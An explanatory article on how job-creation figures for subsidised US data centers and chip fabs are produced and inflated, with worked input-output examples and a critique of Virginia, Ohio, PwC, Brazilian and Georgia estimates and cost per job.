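# Job creation claims in subsidies for data centers and chip fabs

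## What governments subsidise and what they are promised in return

In the United States, federal, state and local governments subsidise data centers and chip fabs, and they usually defend the expense by pointing to jobs. A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes semiconductor chips. Data centers mostly get tax exemptions from states and towns, while fabs also get federal grants and tax credits. Public debate about both tends to focus on a single job figure in a press release, and the people who quote it often mean different things by it.

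### Buildings full of machines

Data center companies follow one of two business models. A hyperscale center runs its owner's workloads. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build them to serve their customers and to do their own computing, including training AI models. A colocation center rents space to other firms, and a single one can have hundreds of corporate tenants, according to Revelio Labs' *Not all data centers are created equal*. Operators measure a center's size by the power it draws. Most older centers draw at most one or two megawatts, while new requests to connect to the grid generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach a thousand, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

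Much of the money spent on a data center goes on equipment. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, puts the cost of a hyperscale center at half a billion dollars or more. That covers the foundation and shell, servers, racks and cabling, and the owner then replaces the servers every two to five years. Most servers come from overseas. For that reason, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study done for Georgia's state auditors on the state's data center exemption, treats server purchases as adding little to the local economy beyond shipping and setup. If a company announces a $2 billion investment in a county, a good part of it may go straight to suppliers abroad.

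Data centers employ far more people during construction than in operation. Industry representatives told Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission that a single building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. According to the same representatives, cited in the commission's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a typical 250,000-square-foot building has a permanent staff of about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Justice and Shepherd give a similar range for the industry, almost always under 100 people per facility and more often under 50. Large campuses employ more. *Data centers and the local workforce* (2026), by the labor-market data firm Lightcast, surveyed several economic reports and found permanent staffs of 50 to 400. Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, is at the top of that range, with 400 jobs on an investment of more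 than $2.5 billion, according to Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*.

Data centers employ so few people because the servers do the computing and there is no product for workers to handle. The staff keep the power, cooling and hardware running and guard the site. Justice and Shepherd estimate that electricity makes up about three-fourths of a typical center's operating expenses. A bigger center therefore needs much more power but only a few more people. In De Soto, Kansas, a developer plans a 600-megawatt data center with 50 permanent jobs, while Panasonic's new battery factory in the same small town should employ 3,000 to 4,000 people. Georgia's state exemption also requires few jobs relative to investment. In the state's more populous counties, a data center qualifies with $250 million of investment and 25 jobs, or $10 million of investment per job.

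A fab is a factory whose machines build transistors and other tiny components on silicon wafers, and it needs engineers and technicians to run and maintain them. A large fab site usually employs thousands of people, but the investment per job is still very high. Samsung's plan to build and expand fabs at two Texas sites came to $37 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). If those sites added 5,000 permanent jobs, the investment would be more than $7 million per job, against roughly $6 million at Altoona. Altoona is generously staffed for a data center, so the figure for a typical data center would be somewhat higher. Still, much of the difference in headcount between fabs and data centers comes from fabs costing more to build.

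### The subsidies

The main state subsidy for data centers is the sales tax exemption, which relieves the owner of tax on servers, equipment and building materials. Roughly 38 states have one. Miller (2026), in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts 37 states with incentives specifically for data centers, all of which include a sales tax exemption. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favors repeal, counts 40 states with some kind of subsidy in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The cost can grow quickly. Virginia's exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to JLARC, and Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*, gives a current estimate of $1.6 billion a year. Where an exemption covers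 replacement servers, the state continues to forgo revenue each time they are replaced, long after construction ends.

Michel (2026) argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a generally available exemption for business inputs makes the tax base more neutral. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should fall on what households finally consume, and that taxing both a firm's servers and the service it sells taxes the same purchase twice. This is a good argument for a state that exempts every firm's equipment, but a weaker one for an exemption that only data centers can claim. In 32 of Miller's 37 states, the exemption is further limited to data centers above a minimum investment, which ranges from $5 million to $500 million.

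According to CBPP, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center subsidies, and eight states passed one. Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' programs. Robinson reports that Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has since proposed ending that state's last exemption for new data centers.

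Property tax abatements reduce the yearly tax on land, buildings or equipment. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* describes them as less common in state law than sales tax exemptions and more varied from place to place. Miller counts five states that offer partial abatements, while states such as Indiana and Mississippi let cities and counties negotiate their own. Altoona gave Meta a 20-year abatement, and De Soto is offering its developer one for 10 years. The sums can matter to a small government. In the five Virginia localities with fairly mature data center markets, the industry supplied from under 1 percent to 31 percent of all local revenue.

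By Miller's count, eleven states exempt the electricity that data centers use from sales tax. Some states give data centers special utility rates, and some operators negotiate rates directly with the utility, as other large industrial customers do. A low negotiated rate is a subsidy only if it doesn't cover the customer's cost to the power system, so this break is the hardest to value. Local governments may also sell land below its market value or prepare a site at public expense, negotiating each deal separately. CBPP found that at least 14 states do not disclose what their data center subsidies cost.

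The large subsidies for fabs are federal. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for companies to build or expand chip factories in the United States. By January 2025 the Department of Commerce had awarded up to $30.7 billion of it to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. The same law created an investment tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25 to 35 percent of qualifying spending on buildings and machines for chip production. The credit can easily be worth more than the grant. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion, for example, was 12.8 percent of its planned investment. Only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026 can claim the credit, unless Congress extends it.

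### One project, several job counts

An announcement can lump together at least five kinds of work:

- **Construction jobs** end when the building does. The proper unit for them is the job-year, meaning one person employed for one year. Two hundred electricians on site for six months make 100 job-years.
- **Permanent jobs** are the jobs in running the finished facility.
- **Contractors** hold some of those permanent jobs but work for another firm, often as guards or maintenance crews. They may or may not appear in the owner's count.
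- **Indirect jobs** are jobs at suppliers. Justice and Shepherd's examples are the cashier at the janitorial supply store and the plant worker at the electrical utility.
- **Induced jobs** are jobs at the shops, restaurants and clinics where all of these people spend their wages.

Analysts estimate indirect and induced jobs rather than count them, using an input-output model, a table of purchases between industries. For Georgia in 2025, Justice and Shepherd put direct construction employment at 15,809 and permanent employment in all the state's data centers at 1,873. Adding indirect and induced jobs raised the totals to 28,350 and 5,471, or about 1.8 jobs in all for each construction job and 2.9 for each permanent one.

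Given those ratios, an announcement can make a project's job figure look much larger without saying anything false. A hypothetical company plans a large data center in a rural county and expects 100 people to work there after it opens. Construction will last two years, with an average of 1,300 workers on site and a peak of 1,500.

The same project can be credited with 100, 1,500 or 5,000 jobs, depending on what is counted. The lowest figure is the number of people who will still work there in five years. If half of them are contractors, the company's own payroll is 50. The construction firm's figure of 1,500 is its peak workforce. The company's consultant counts job-years and applies multipliers. Two years of construction at an average of 1,300 workers makes 2,600 job-years, which the consultant multiplies by 1.8 to get 4,680 jobs. The 100 permanent jobs, multiplied by 2.9, become 290. The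 total is 4,970, which the press release rounds to 5,000.

Each input to the 5,000 is defensible, but the total adds two different units. About 4,700 of the "jobs" are single years of work that will end when the center opens, and the other 290 are positions that may last for decades. Converting everything to job-years is fairer and also helps the company's case, because the 100 permanent positions would supply 2,000 job-years over 20 years, not far short of the 2,600 from construction. None of these figures measures how many of the jobs would have come to the county without a subsidy.

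Job figures in real announcements vary at least as widely. President Trump said OpenAI's Stargate venture, a plan to build AI data centers across the United States, would create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". eWeek, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that a one-million-square-foot facility at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, would take 1,500 people to build and about 100 to run. Oracle has since said in *AI data centers create local jobs* (2026) that more than 8,000 construction workers have supported the Abilene project to date. That is a running total of people, so someone who worked there for six weeks counts the same as someone who stayed two years.

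The same problem affects state and national totals. The industry's defenders often cite JLARC's estimate that data centers support 74,000 jobs in Virginia. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from GMU CARE at George Mason University, splits that figure into 59,000 construction jobs and 15,000 in operations. It adds that opponents also mislead when they count only permanent staff and leave out the large construction workforce. A study sponsored by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, put direct employment nationwide at just over 1 million in 2024, without separating construction workers from operating staff. The country has roughly 4,000 data centers, according to CBS News. A million permanent employees would mean 250 at each, five times the number at JLARC's typical building, so the total almost certainly includes many construction workers or others who are not operating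 staff at the sites.

### Why jobs, and what else governments want

Politicians promote these projects as a source of jobs even though the buildings employ few people. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies development incentives, told Straight Arrow that a subsidy lets politicians take credit for a project, and that research shows voters respond to this. A job count is useful for this purpose because it is easy to understand and can be announced years before anyone can check it. State laws often emphasize jobs too. Georgia's exemption lists creating high-quality jobs among its purposes, although Justice and Shepherd conclude that the main benefit of a data center to a state or local economy is tax revenue.

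Many mayors agree with them, and some count the small payroll as an advantage. Altoona's mayor, Dean O'Connor, described a big tax base that puts very little strain on services such as police and fire. De Soto's mayor, Rick Walker, likes that the planned center will not compete with the battery factory for workers. He expects fees and sales taxes on its electricity to bring in $10 million a year, more than the city's current budgeted spending of $8.8 million. Tax revenue is a coherent reason to want a data center, but a tax abatement gives away part of that revenue, which Jensen described as "undercutting exactly what you're trying to maximize".

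Congress funded fabs for a different reason, to secure the country's supply of chips. The American share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, and much of the new capacity went to East Asia, where a war or a blockade could cut it off. The CHIPS Act required the Department of Commerce to favor applicants who would close gaps in the domestic supply chain and supply the chips that national security and critical infrastructure require. Supporters of data centers now make a similar case, which does not depend on how many people the centers employ. According to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they argue that the United States cannot cede AI infrastructure to its geopolitical competitors, and that pausing construction would amount to surrendering technological leadership.

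## How a job forecast is calculated

The 5,000 jobs in the hypothetical press release came from two multipliers, 1.8 for construction jobs and 2.9 for permanent ones. Analysts get such multipliers from an input-output model, a set of linear equations that traces new spending through a table of purchases between industries. The economist Wassily Leontief began developing the method in the 1930s. Many American analysts now use IMPLAN, input-output software that academics first built in the 1970s for the U.S. Forest Service, according to *Economic Impact of Data Centers in Ohio* (2025), a forecast by three economists for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation.

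### From spending to jobs

The analyst starts with a project's budget and strikes out whatever the company buys elsewhere. Land usually goes too, because a land sale only moves an asset from one owner to another. What remains is the project's spending on local producers, which economists call final demand. Those producers buy supplies, their suppliers buy supplies of their own, and the rounds get smaller each time because some of the money leaves the area or goes to wages, profits and taxes. The total output of each industry, after all the rounds, is:

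x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

- f is the final demand, a list with one entry for each industry.
- A is the table of local purchases. The entry in row i and column j is the number of dollars that industry j spends on local industry i to produce one dollar of output.
- I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It plays the part that the number 1 plays in ordinary arithmetic.
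- x is the answer, a list of each industry's total output.

The ⁻¹ stands for the matrix inverse, the matrix equivalent of division. Multiplying f by this inverse gives the sum of all the rounds of spending, f + Af + A²f + …, where f is the first spending, Af is what the first producers buy, and A²f is what their suppliers buy. To get jobs, the analyst multiplies each industry's output by e, its jobs per dollar of output, and adds up the results.

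Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center, with $200 million going to construction, $680 million to equipment and the rest to land and other costs. These are roughly the proportions in Virginia. Suppose also that the local economy has only two industries: construction, and a "supplies" industry that covers everything else, from cable wholesalers to restaurants. For each dollar of output, builders spend 40 cents on local supplies, while supply firms spend 18 cents on each other and 5 cents on builders, for repairs. A million dollars of output takes 5 jobs in construction and 4 in supplies.

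If all the equipment comes from outside the area, the only entry in f is the $200 million for building. In millions of dollars, the formula then amounts to two equations:

construction output = 200 + 0.05 × supplies output

supplies output = 0.40 × construction output + 0.18 × supplies output

The solution is $205 million of construction and $100 million of supplies. At 5 jobs per million dollars, construction accounts for 1,025 jobs. At 4 jobs per million, supplies account for another 400, for a total of 1,425. The first $200 million of construction accounts for 1,000 direct jobs, and the other 425 jobs are indirect.

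The induced jobs come from workers spending their wages. If each of the 1,425 workers spends $40,000 a year at local businesses, supply firms get another $57 million of demand. Running the equations again gives about 303 more jobs. Those workers spend money too, and repeating the calculation until the additions become negligible gives about 385 induced jobs in all. IMPLAN calculates the same figure in one step by treating households as another industry, which sells labor and buys groceries. The total is then 1,810 jobs, or 1.8 for every direct job.

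The result depends heavily on how much of the equipment the analyst treats as local output:

| Equipment spending counted as local | Direct | Indirect | Induced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 425 | 385 | 1,810 |
| A quarter ($170 million) | 1,680 | 650 | 630 | 2,960 |
| All ($680 million) | 3,720 | 1,320 | 1,360 | 6,400 |

The building and its construction crew are the same in every row. An analyst who enters the whole budget as local spending gets more than three times as many jobs as one who leaves out imported servers. All of these figures are job-years, because jobs per dollar is a year's employment divided by a year's output. If construction takes two years, the 1,810 job-years in the first row mean about 900 people at work at a time.

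### Why the totals tend to run high

The easiest error to check is counting imported equipment as local spending. The *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) from Virginia's economic development agency, VEDP, puts tax-exempt equipment and software at about 68 percent of data center investment in both of the years it lists. JLARC notes that Virginia has no major server manufacturer, though it has suppliers of cooling systems, electrical gear and raised floors. So some of the 68 percent stays in the state, but most leaves. The Ohio economists handled this by limiting local construction to about 20 percent of each project's investment. They assigned the rest to sectors such as wholesale trade, or left it out as spending outside the region.

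A subtler problem is that the table has fixed proportions and no limits on supply, so twice the spending always gives twice the jobs. If a developer can pay for 1,000 construction workers, the calculation includes 1,000 workers at the going wage, as if they had all been unemployed. This may be close to the truth where unemployment is high, but in a busy region the contractor hires many of them away from other building sites, and those projects then pay more or wait. The forecast counts the jobs at the data center without subtracting the jobs at the projects it delays.

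Data centers in Northern Virginia have probably both drawn construction workers from other projects and brought new workers into the trades. A construction supplier and contractor told JLARC that data centers made up a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two-thirds of its backlog, which suggests that other projects had to compete for the same crews. But an electricians' union said that its apprenticeship program had grown from 300 to 500 people per training course because of data center demand. Those extra apprentices add to the workforce, although they take years to train.

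The model also holds electricity prices fixed. It counts the jobs that a data center's power purchases support at the utility. If the new demand raises everyone's rates, households and other businesses have less to spend elsewhere, and the model leaves out the jobs lost as a result.

A state that exempts servers from sales tax has to spend less or tax something else, and either choice eliminates jobs somewhere. JLARC is unusual in having tested this. It modeled the average yearly cost of Virginia's exemption from 2021 to 2023, $573 million, as ordinary state spending. In the model, that spending supported about 5,100 jobs. Subtracting them lowered the industry's net total from 74,000 to 69,000.

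The adjustment credits the exemption with every data center in the state, which is the only reason the exemption looks like an excellent bargain. Evaluators in Georgia, by contrast, cut their model's results by 70 percent to allow for centers that would have come anyway. The Ohio economists subtracted tax breaks from the price of the project, so a $100 million building with $5 million of forgiven tax entered the model as $95 million of spending. This rightly avoids counting the tax saving as new demand, but it doesn't subtract the jobs the state could have supported with the $5 million.

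### Virginia's 74,000 jobs

JLARC commissioned the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center to do the modeling. The published appendix has enough detail to rebuild the main steps.

For construction, the modelers started with the spending data center companies had reported to the state and scaled it up to cover centers that don't use the exemption. The total for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 was $12.7 billion for building and site work and $44 billion for equipment and software. They counted all of the building and site work and a quarter of the equipment and software as Virginia output, which averages $7.9 billion a year. From that, the model estimated 35,000 direct jobs, with 28,000 in construction and 7,000 in making and installing equipment. Suppliers and workers' spending added 24,000, for a total of 59,000.

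The 25 percent share for equipment is an assumption. That share accounts for nearly half of the $7.9 billion but only a fifth of the direct jobs, so lowering it would reduce the total without changing the overall conclusion.

For operations, the modelers started from employment. To exclude contractors, whom the model counts as indirect, they halved the number of jobs that companies had reported to the state. After some smaller adjustments, their estimate was 4,373 direct employees earning $419 million. They assumed that pay made up 15 percent of operating spending, which implies a total of about $2.8 billion a year, and that electricity made up 40 percent.

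These two percentages replaced IMPLAN's standard figures, which describe a different kind of business. The industry code for data centers, 518210, also covers web hosting, document scanning and some software development. In Virginia in 2016, only 15 percent of the jobs under that code were in data centers. IMPLAN's typical firm under the code spends less than 1 percent of its output on electricity and 24 percent on pay. Correcting the electricity share alone lowered the operations multiplier by about 20 percent, because a dollar of electricity supports fewer jobs than a dollar of wages.

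The result was 14,817 jobs from operations, or 3.4 for each direct job. That ratio is high partly because many of the "indirect" jobs belong to guards and electricians who work full time in the building. JLARC separately estimated that employees and contractors together held just over 8,000 full-time jobs in the state's data centers in 2023. The operations total is less than 1.9 times that number.

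The combined figure of 74,000 jobs is an annual average for that period, and it includes 59,000 construction jobs measured in job-years. JLARC warned that the industry would have to keep growing for Virginia to keep the same economic benefit.

The Data Center Coalition's *JLARC Statement* and *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout for Minnesota legislators, both cite the total without separating construction jobs from operations jobs. A Minnesota town that wants to know how many jobs will remain after construction would learn more from the operations figure, which is 15,000 jobs across the largest data center market in the world.

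### The industry's national total

The accounting and consulting firm PwC published the largest estimate, a total of 5.5 million jobs in 2024, in *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the Data Center Coalition paid for. Just over 1 million of these jobs are direct, 2.8 million are indirect and induced jobs from operations, and 1.7 million come from capital spending on construction and equipment.

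The million direct jobs don't include construction workers, whom PwC counts as indirect. The number is so high because PwC includes everyone under code 518210 and part of the workforce of neighboring IT industries, where it judges that firms provide the same services. The Ohio economists credit California with roughly 81,000 operating jobs, about 17 percent of the national total, which implies a total near 480,000, about half of PwC's count. Defining the industry by its services is reasonable, because cloud computing involves people who never enter a server hall, but approving a data center is unlikely to bring those people's jobs to a county.

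PwC reports that each direct job supports 4.5 others, for a multiplier of 5.5. A separate problem with this multiplier is that the total includes jobs from capital spending but the direct count excludes construction workers, so a construction boom raises the multiplier even if data centers hire nobody. This is almost exactly what happened between 2023 and 2024, when direct employment rose by 300, from 1,004,780 to 1,005,080, while the total rose by about 781,000 and the multiplier went from 4.7 to 5.5. Multiplying a new center's permanent staff by 5.5 therefore attributes construction jobs to the permanent staff. PwC's multiplier for operations alone is 3.8.

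PwC's state totals also include jobs that depend on data centers in other states. For Wyoming, PwC lists 1,000 direct jobs and a total of 6,680. That total includes 2,850 jobs from Wyoming businesses and workers serving the industry elsewhere in the country. Wyoming's own tax exemption did not create these jobs, though they may well exist.

Estimates for Virginia show how much these choices matter. JLARC estimates 74,000 jobs a year for 2021 to 2023, and the technology trade group NVTC (2026) estimates more than 112,000 for 2025. According to the Ohio economists, the 2025 edition of PwC's study gives 113,200 for 2023. The 2026 edition gives 201,100 for 2024, including jobs that depend on centers in other states. The industry grew quickly over this period, but it is unlikely to have grown by nearly 80 percent in the single year between PwC's two figures, especially since PwC's national count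 of direct jobs hardly changed.

### Ohio's 95,200 jobs

The Ohio Chamber's economists put the state's total at 95,217 jobs in 2024. They counted 17,320 people in operations and 19,537 in construction and other capital projects. Suppliers added about 30,300 jobs and household spending 28,000. The Chamber's research foundation published the study in October 2025. The Chamber's senior lobbyist, Rick Carfagna, told the radio station WYSO (2025) that the economic benefits outweighed the energy demands and environmental harm, and the Chamber planned to keep making that case to legislators.

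The economists took care to remove imports, deduct land, and raise the electricity share to 40 percent, following JLARC. Their overall multiplier, about 2.6, is less than half of PwC's. Their starting count of 17,320 operating jobs is the weak point, because they took it from all of industry code 518210. It is more than twice JLARC's estimate for employees and contractors in Virginia, which has far more data centers. The corrected electricity share makes the average firm in the model resemble a data center, but the headcount still includes software developers and document scanners.

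Other counts for Ohio are much lower. Axios (2025) found 11,791 people working in what appears to be the same industry code, using Census Bureau data. IMPLAN also includes self-employed workers, which may explain some of the gap. According to WYSO (2026), the Weldon Cooper Center's *Economic, Fiscal and Energy-related Impacts of Data Centers in the Great Lakes*, supported by the Joyce Foundation, estimated about 22,300 short-term jobs and 4,500 permanent ones in Ohio as of 2024. Even if all 4,500 are jobs directly with data centers, they equal about a quarter of the Chamber's operating jobs. A researcher on the project told WYSO that the team's numbers were lower than those of earlier studies, and that the real economic impact came through property tax.

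The Chamber's economists also give a multiplier of roughly 5.5 for operations alone, which looks like a mistake. Dividing all 95,217 jobs by the 17,320 operating jobs gives 5.5, so the figure seems to include construction workers and their suppliers. The comparable ratio is 3.4 in JLARC's model and 3.8 in PwC's. A town council that applied the Ohio figure to a center with 100 permanent staff would expect 550 lasting jobs in the state, compared with 340 using JLARC's ratio.

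### Brazil's forecast for a single center

In July 2026, FGV Projetos, the consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation, published a forecast for a 100-megawatt AI data center. Scala Data Centers and the gas company Norgás commissioned the forecast. *Data Centers* (Santos Filho, 2026) reports a forecast investment of about 25 billion reais, with 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and deployment and 1,860 permanent positions.

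The forecast of 12,560 jobs covers the whole construction period. If the figure is in job-years, as input-output results normally are, a three-year project would employ about 4,200 people on average, including those at suppliers.

The permanent figure is harder to accept. The Ohio study's cost-benefit analysis assumes that a hypothetical center of the same size spends $130,000 per megawatt on staff, or $13 million a year. At the $76,000 average wage that the economists report for the industry, this would pay about 170 people. Most of the 1,860 positions in Brazil must therefore be outside the data center. Even if the Brazilian center employed twice as many people, 340, each of them would need to support about 4.5 other jobs, compared with 2.4 in JLARC's model. Lower wages or more local suppliers might explain part of the difference, but explaining all of it would require much lower wages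 and many more local suppliers.

### What the modelers say in reply

Forecasters are often more careful than the people who quote them. PwC states that its results represent activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created or guaranteed in future periods". It lists fixed prices, fixed proportions and missing supply constraints among the method's limits, and advises caution. On this view, the forecasts measure gross activity, and critics are wrong to fault them for not measuring newly created activity.

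A forecast can reasonably include jobs beyond a site's own staff. The people who pour the concrete, make the switchgear and cook lunch for the crew hold real jobs that a count of on-site staff misses. JLARC found that suppliers of electrical and cooling equipment had recently moved to or expanded in Virginia because of its large data center market. States can also use gross figures for planning. Construction accounts for about 80 percent of Virginia's total, which gives legislators a good idea of how many workers would need other projects if building slowed.

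Modelers also point out that their method leaves out some benefits, because it traces a data center's purchases back to its suppliers but doesn't count what customers do with the computing. Santos Filho argues that a center should get credit for the jobs it makes possible at software companies, hospitals, banks and universities. This could matter a great deal for a whole country, but it is a weaker argument for a state or town subsidy, because a hospital in Ohio can usually rent computing from a data center in Virginia.

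The gross job figure from an input-output model doesn't justify a subsidy. The model can estimate how many jobs depend on a project's spending if the budget, the local share and the industry's spending pattern are right. It can't show how many more people have work than if the project had gone elsewhere, because it doesn't model the local economy without the project. JLARC's model would give the same 74,000 jobs whether the tax exemption had attracted every data center in Virginia or none of them.

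## How many of the jobs the subsidy caused, and at what cost

An evaluator needs the but-for share to estimate how many of the forecast jobs a subsidy caused. This is the percentage of subsidised activity that would not have happened in the state without the subsidy. If ten similar data centers claim a state's sales tax exemption and seven would have been built there anyway, the but-for share is 30 percent. The exemption caused the jobs at three centers, and the state gave up tax revenue on the other seven without gaining any jobs in return.

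Published assumptions about the share of data center activity that subsidies cause range from zero to 100 percent. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024) credits Virginia's exemption with all of the activity at the data centers that use it. Justice and Shepherd observe that a report by Good Jobs First appears to assume a share of zero. The choice of share can change the estimated cost per job by a factor of ten or more.

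### How researchers estimate the share

Researchers have to infer the share of jobs an exemption caused, because nobody can observe the same state with and without it in the same year. *Debunked 25 Studies on Corporate Handouts* (2023), by Reinvent Albany, an advocacy group that opposes most business subsidies, lists three main methods: surveys of firms, case studies, and econometric analysis, which uses statistics to compare places with different policies.

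The simplest way to estimate how many jobs a subsidy caused is to survey companies. In a survey of data center owners by the builder Mortenson Construction, only 3 percent ranked tax credits and local incentives as the most important factor in choosing a site. Incentives may still decide more than 3 percent of site choices, because a company that cares most about electricity may use taxes to choose between two states with equally good power supplies. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate a subsidy's importance when a government asks, since their answers may affect whether it continues. Industry representatives told Georgia's evaluators that incentives might not "seal the deal" but that a lack of them could "kill the deal".

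Case studies cover fewer decisions in more detail. In 2009, North Carolina seemed to be Apple's first choice for a data center until the company indicated that it preferred Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. An outside observer can't tell from these events whether the law changed Apple's mind or Apple expressed interest in Virginia in order to get the law.

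Econometric studies cover many decisions at once, usually by checking whether investment or employment grows faster after states adopt an incentive. The main difficulty is that states don't adopt incentives at random. If legislators pass an exemption when developers are already looking for land, some of the growth that follows would have happened anyway, and a simple comparison counts all of it as an effect of the law.

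Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 34 estimates from studies of business incentives in general. He found that typical incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of location decisions, according to the institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives*. At those rates, a government subsidises between four and fifty jobs for every one it causes.

Bartik's range applies to incentives of typical size, and a large enough discount should tip more decisions. The exemption on servers can be large. Virginia's evaluators once estimated its value at around 21 percent of operating costs for new activity over 20 years. A share somewhat above 25 percent is therefore plausible for data centers, but a share of 90 percent would be far outside the usual results and would need separate evidence.

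### Georgia's share falls from 90 percent to 30

Georgia enacted its exemption in 2018, and researchers at the University of Georgia have evaluated it twice for the state's auditors. When Hardee, Hill and Shepherd wrote the 2022 evaluation, so few companies had claimed the exemption that confidentiality rules prevented the revenue department from releasing even aggregate figures. The researchers relied on company websites, press releases, interviews and earlier studies, and they assumed that the exemption had caused 90 percent of the state's data center activity.

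The central assumption for Georgia, 90 percent, is the upper end of a rough estimate for Virginia in JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which called Virginia's exemption relatively effective. JLARC calculated how much the exemption saved data centers and inferred from the size of the saving that the exemption could induce up to 90 percent of their activity. It also warned that executives weigh many factors and that the effect was hard to estimate precisely.

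Justice and Shepherd had much better data for the December 2025 evaluation. The revenue department supplied information on 34 data centers that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and the real estate data firm Aterio supplied a list of centers in all 50 states. The researchers used this to estimate a fixed-effects regression, a model that in general takes this form:

activity in a state and year = the state's usual level + the effect of an exemption + the effects of other measured changes + an unexplained remainder

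The state's usual level is the "fixed effect". It accounts for advantages that stay the same over time, such as a low risk of earthquakes, and so keeps them out of the exemption's estimated effect. The model also accounts for other measured changes, including those in electricity rates, labor availability, and wages in data processing and web hosting. If such a model predicts 70 units of activity without an exemption and 100 with it, the but-for share is 30 percent, the figure Justice and Shepherd reached.

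The two evaluations use "but for" in opposite senses. In the 2022 tables, "10% but for" means that 10 percent of activity would have come without the exemption. In the 2025 tables, "30% but for" means that the exemption caused 30 percent of activity. A legislator who compared only the labels would think the estimated effect had tripled, but it fell by two-thirds, from 90 percent of activity to 30 percent.

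The newer estimate is better founded because it uses information about where companies actually built, but it has several weaknesses. The employment data in the model are themselves estimates, which the researchers calculated from Aterio's list of buildings and the number of workers per thousand square feet in Georgia's tax applications. They therefore assumed that a center in Oregon has as many workers per square foot as one in Georgia, and the model mostly explains where companies put floor space.

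A fixed effect also can't account for advantages that change over time. Atlanta gained a trained construction workforce and a local supply chain while the exemption was in force. If the estimate includes growth that came from those advantages, 30 percent is too high. But it could also understate the effect of repeal, because most other states offer an incentive and a state that repealed its own would be at a disadvantage. The model also has few useful comparisons because so few states have no incentive.

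The evaluation gives no margin of error and omits the model's coefficients, so readers can't tell whether 15 or 45 percent would fit the data nearly as well. It also applies 30 percent to every year from 2018 to 2030, even though the researchers say an exemption's influence changes as a market matures and other states compete. The 30 percent figure is best treated as a reasonable central estimate with a wide, unknown range.

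### What a job cost Georgia

Including indirect and induced jobs, Georgia's totals for fiscal 2025 were 28,350 jobs from construction and 5,471 from operations. Multiplying by 30 percent gives 8,505 and 1,641, or 10,146 jobs that the exemption caused. *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*, from the Atlanta public radio station WABE, reported the larger figures as jobs that data centers created. This fairly describes the model's output, but a reader could easily think the tax break caused all 33,821 jobs.

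The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in forgone tax that year. The activity it caused brought back $41.5 million in other state taxes, so the net cost was $432.6 million, or about $42,600 for each of the 10,146 jobs. The state auditors' summary of Justice and Shepherd, revised in January 2026, gives $42,646 per job. The small difference is probably due to rounding.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other but-for shares and other definitions of a job:

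| Jobs counted | 10% share | 30% share | 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | $136,000 | $42,600 | $11,500 |
| Direct jobs, construction and operations | $260,000 | $81,600 | $22,000 |
| All operations jobs | $841,000 | $264,000 | $71,000 |
| Direct operations jobs | $2.5 million | $770,000 | $207,000 |

Every figure in the table is the cost of one job for one year, since both the tax and the jobs are measured annually. The bottom row includes only people who work for the data centers. If the exemption accounts for 30 percent of those jobs, it accounts for about 560.

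The two operations rows probably overstate the cost per job in a growing industry. They divide all of a year's forgone tax by the permanent jobs that exist that year, although much of the tax is on equipment for centers that have only just opened. Justice and Shepherd project that the value of operations will grow more than fivefold between 2025 and 2030, while the net cost rises to $780 million. If operations jobs grow as fast as the value of operations, the cost per operations job will fall from $264,000 to about $84,000 a year. That is still a high price for a job, especially since the job would need the same support the following year.

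The standard formula also makes the exemption look worse than it is. It counts all $474 million as lost revenue, but if 30 percent of the centers would have gone elsewhere, Georgia could never have collected the tax on their equipment. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge this but leave the full amount in their calculation. Removing the tax Georgia could not have collected leaves $332 million on centers that would have come anyway. Subtracting the $41.5 million in other taxes brings the loss to about $290 million, or $28,600 per job.

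If the exemption attracted 90 percent of the centers, the correction reverses the result, and Georgia comes out ahead. It would lose $47 million on the few centers that would have come anyway and collect $125 million in other taxes because of the rest. The break-even share is about 77 percent. Supporters of exemptions are right that a tax break can pay for itself if it changes enough companies' decisions, but Georgia's current estimate of the share is far below 77 percent.

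The state could also have collected the money and spent it. Justice and Shepherd estimate that spending $474 million on schools, health care and other services would support 10,371 jobs, slightly more than the 10,146 from the exemption. This again assumes that Georgia could have collected the whole amount. With the corrected figure of $290 million, public spending would support around 6,400 jobs, about 3,800 fewer than the exemption.

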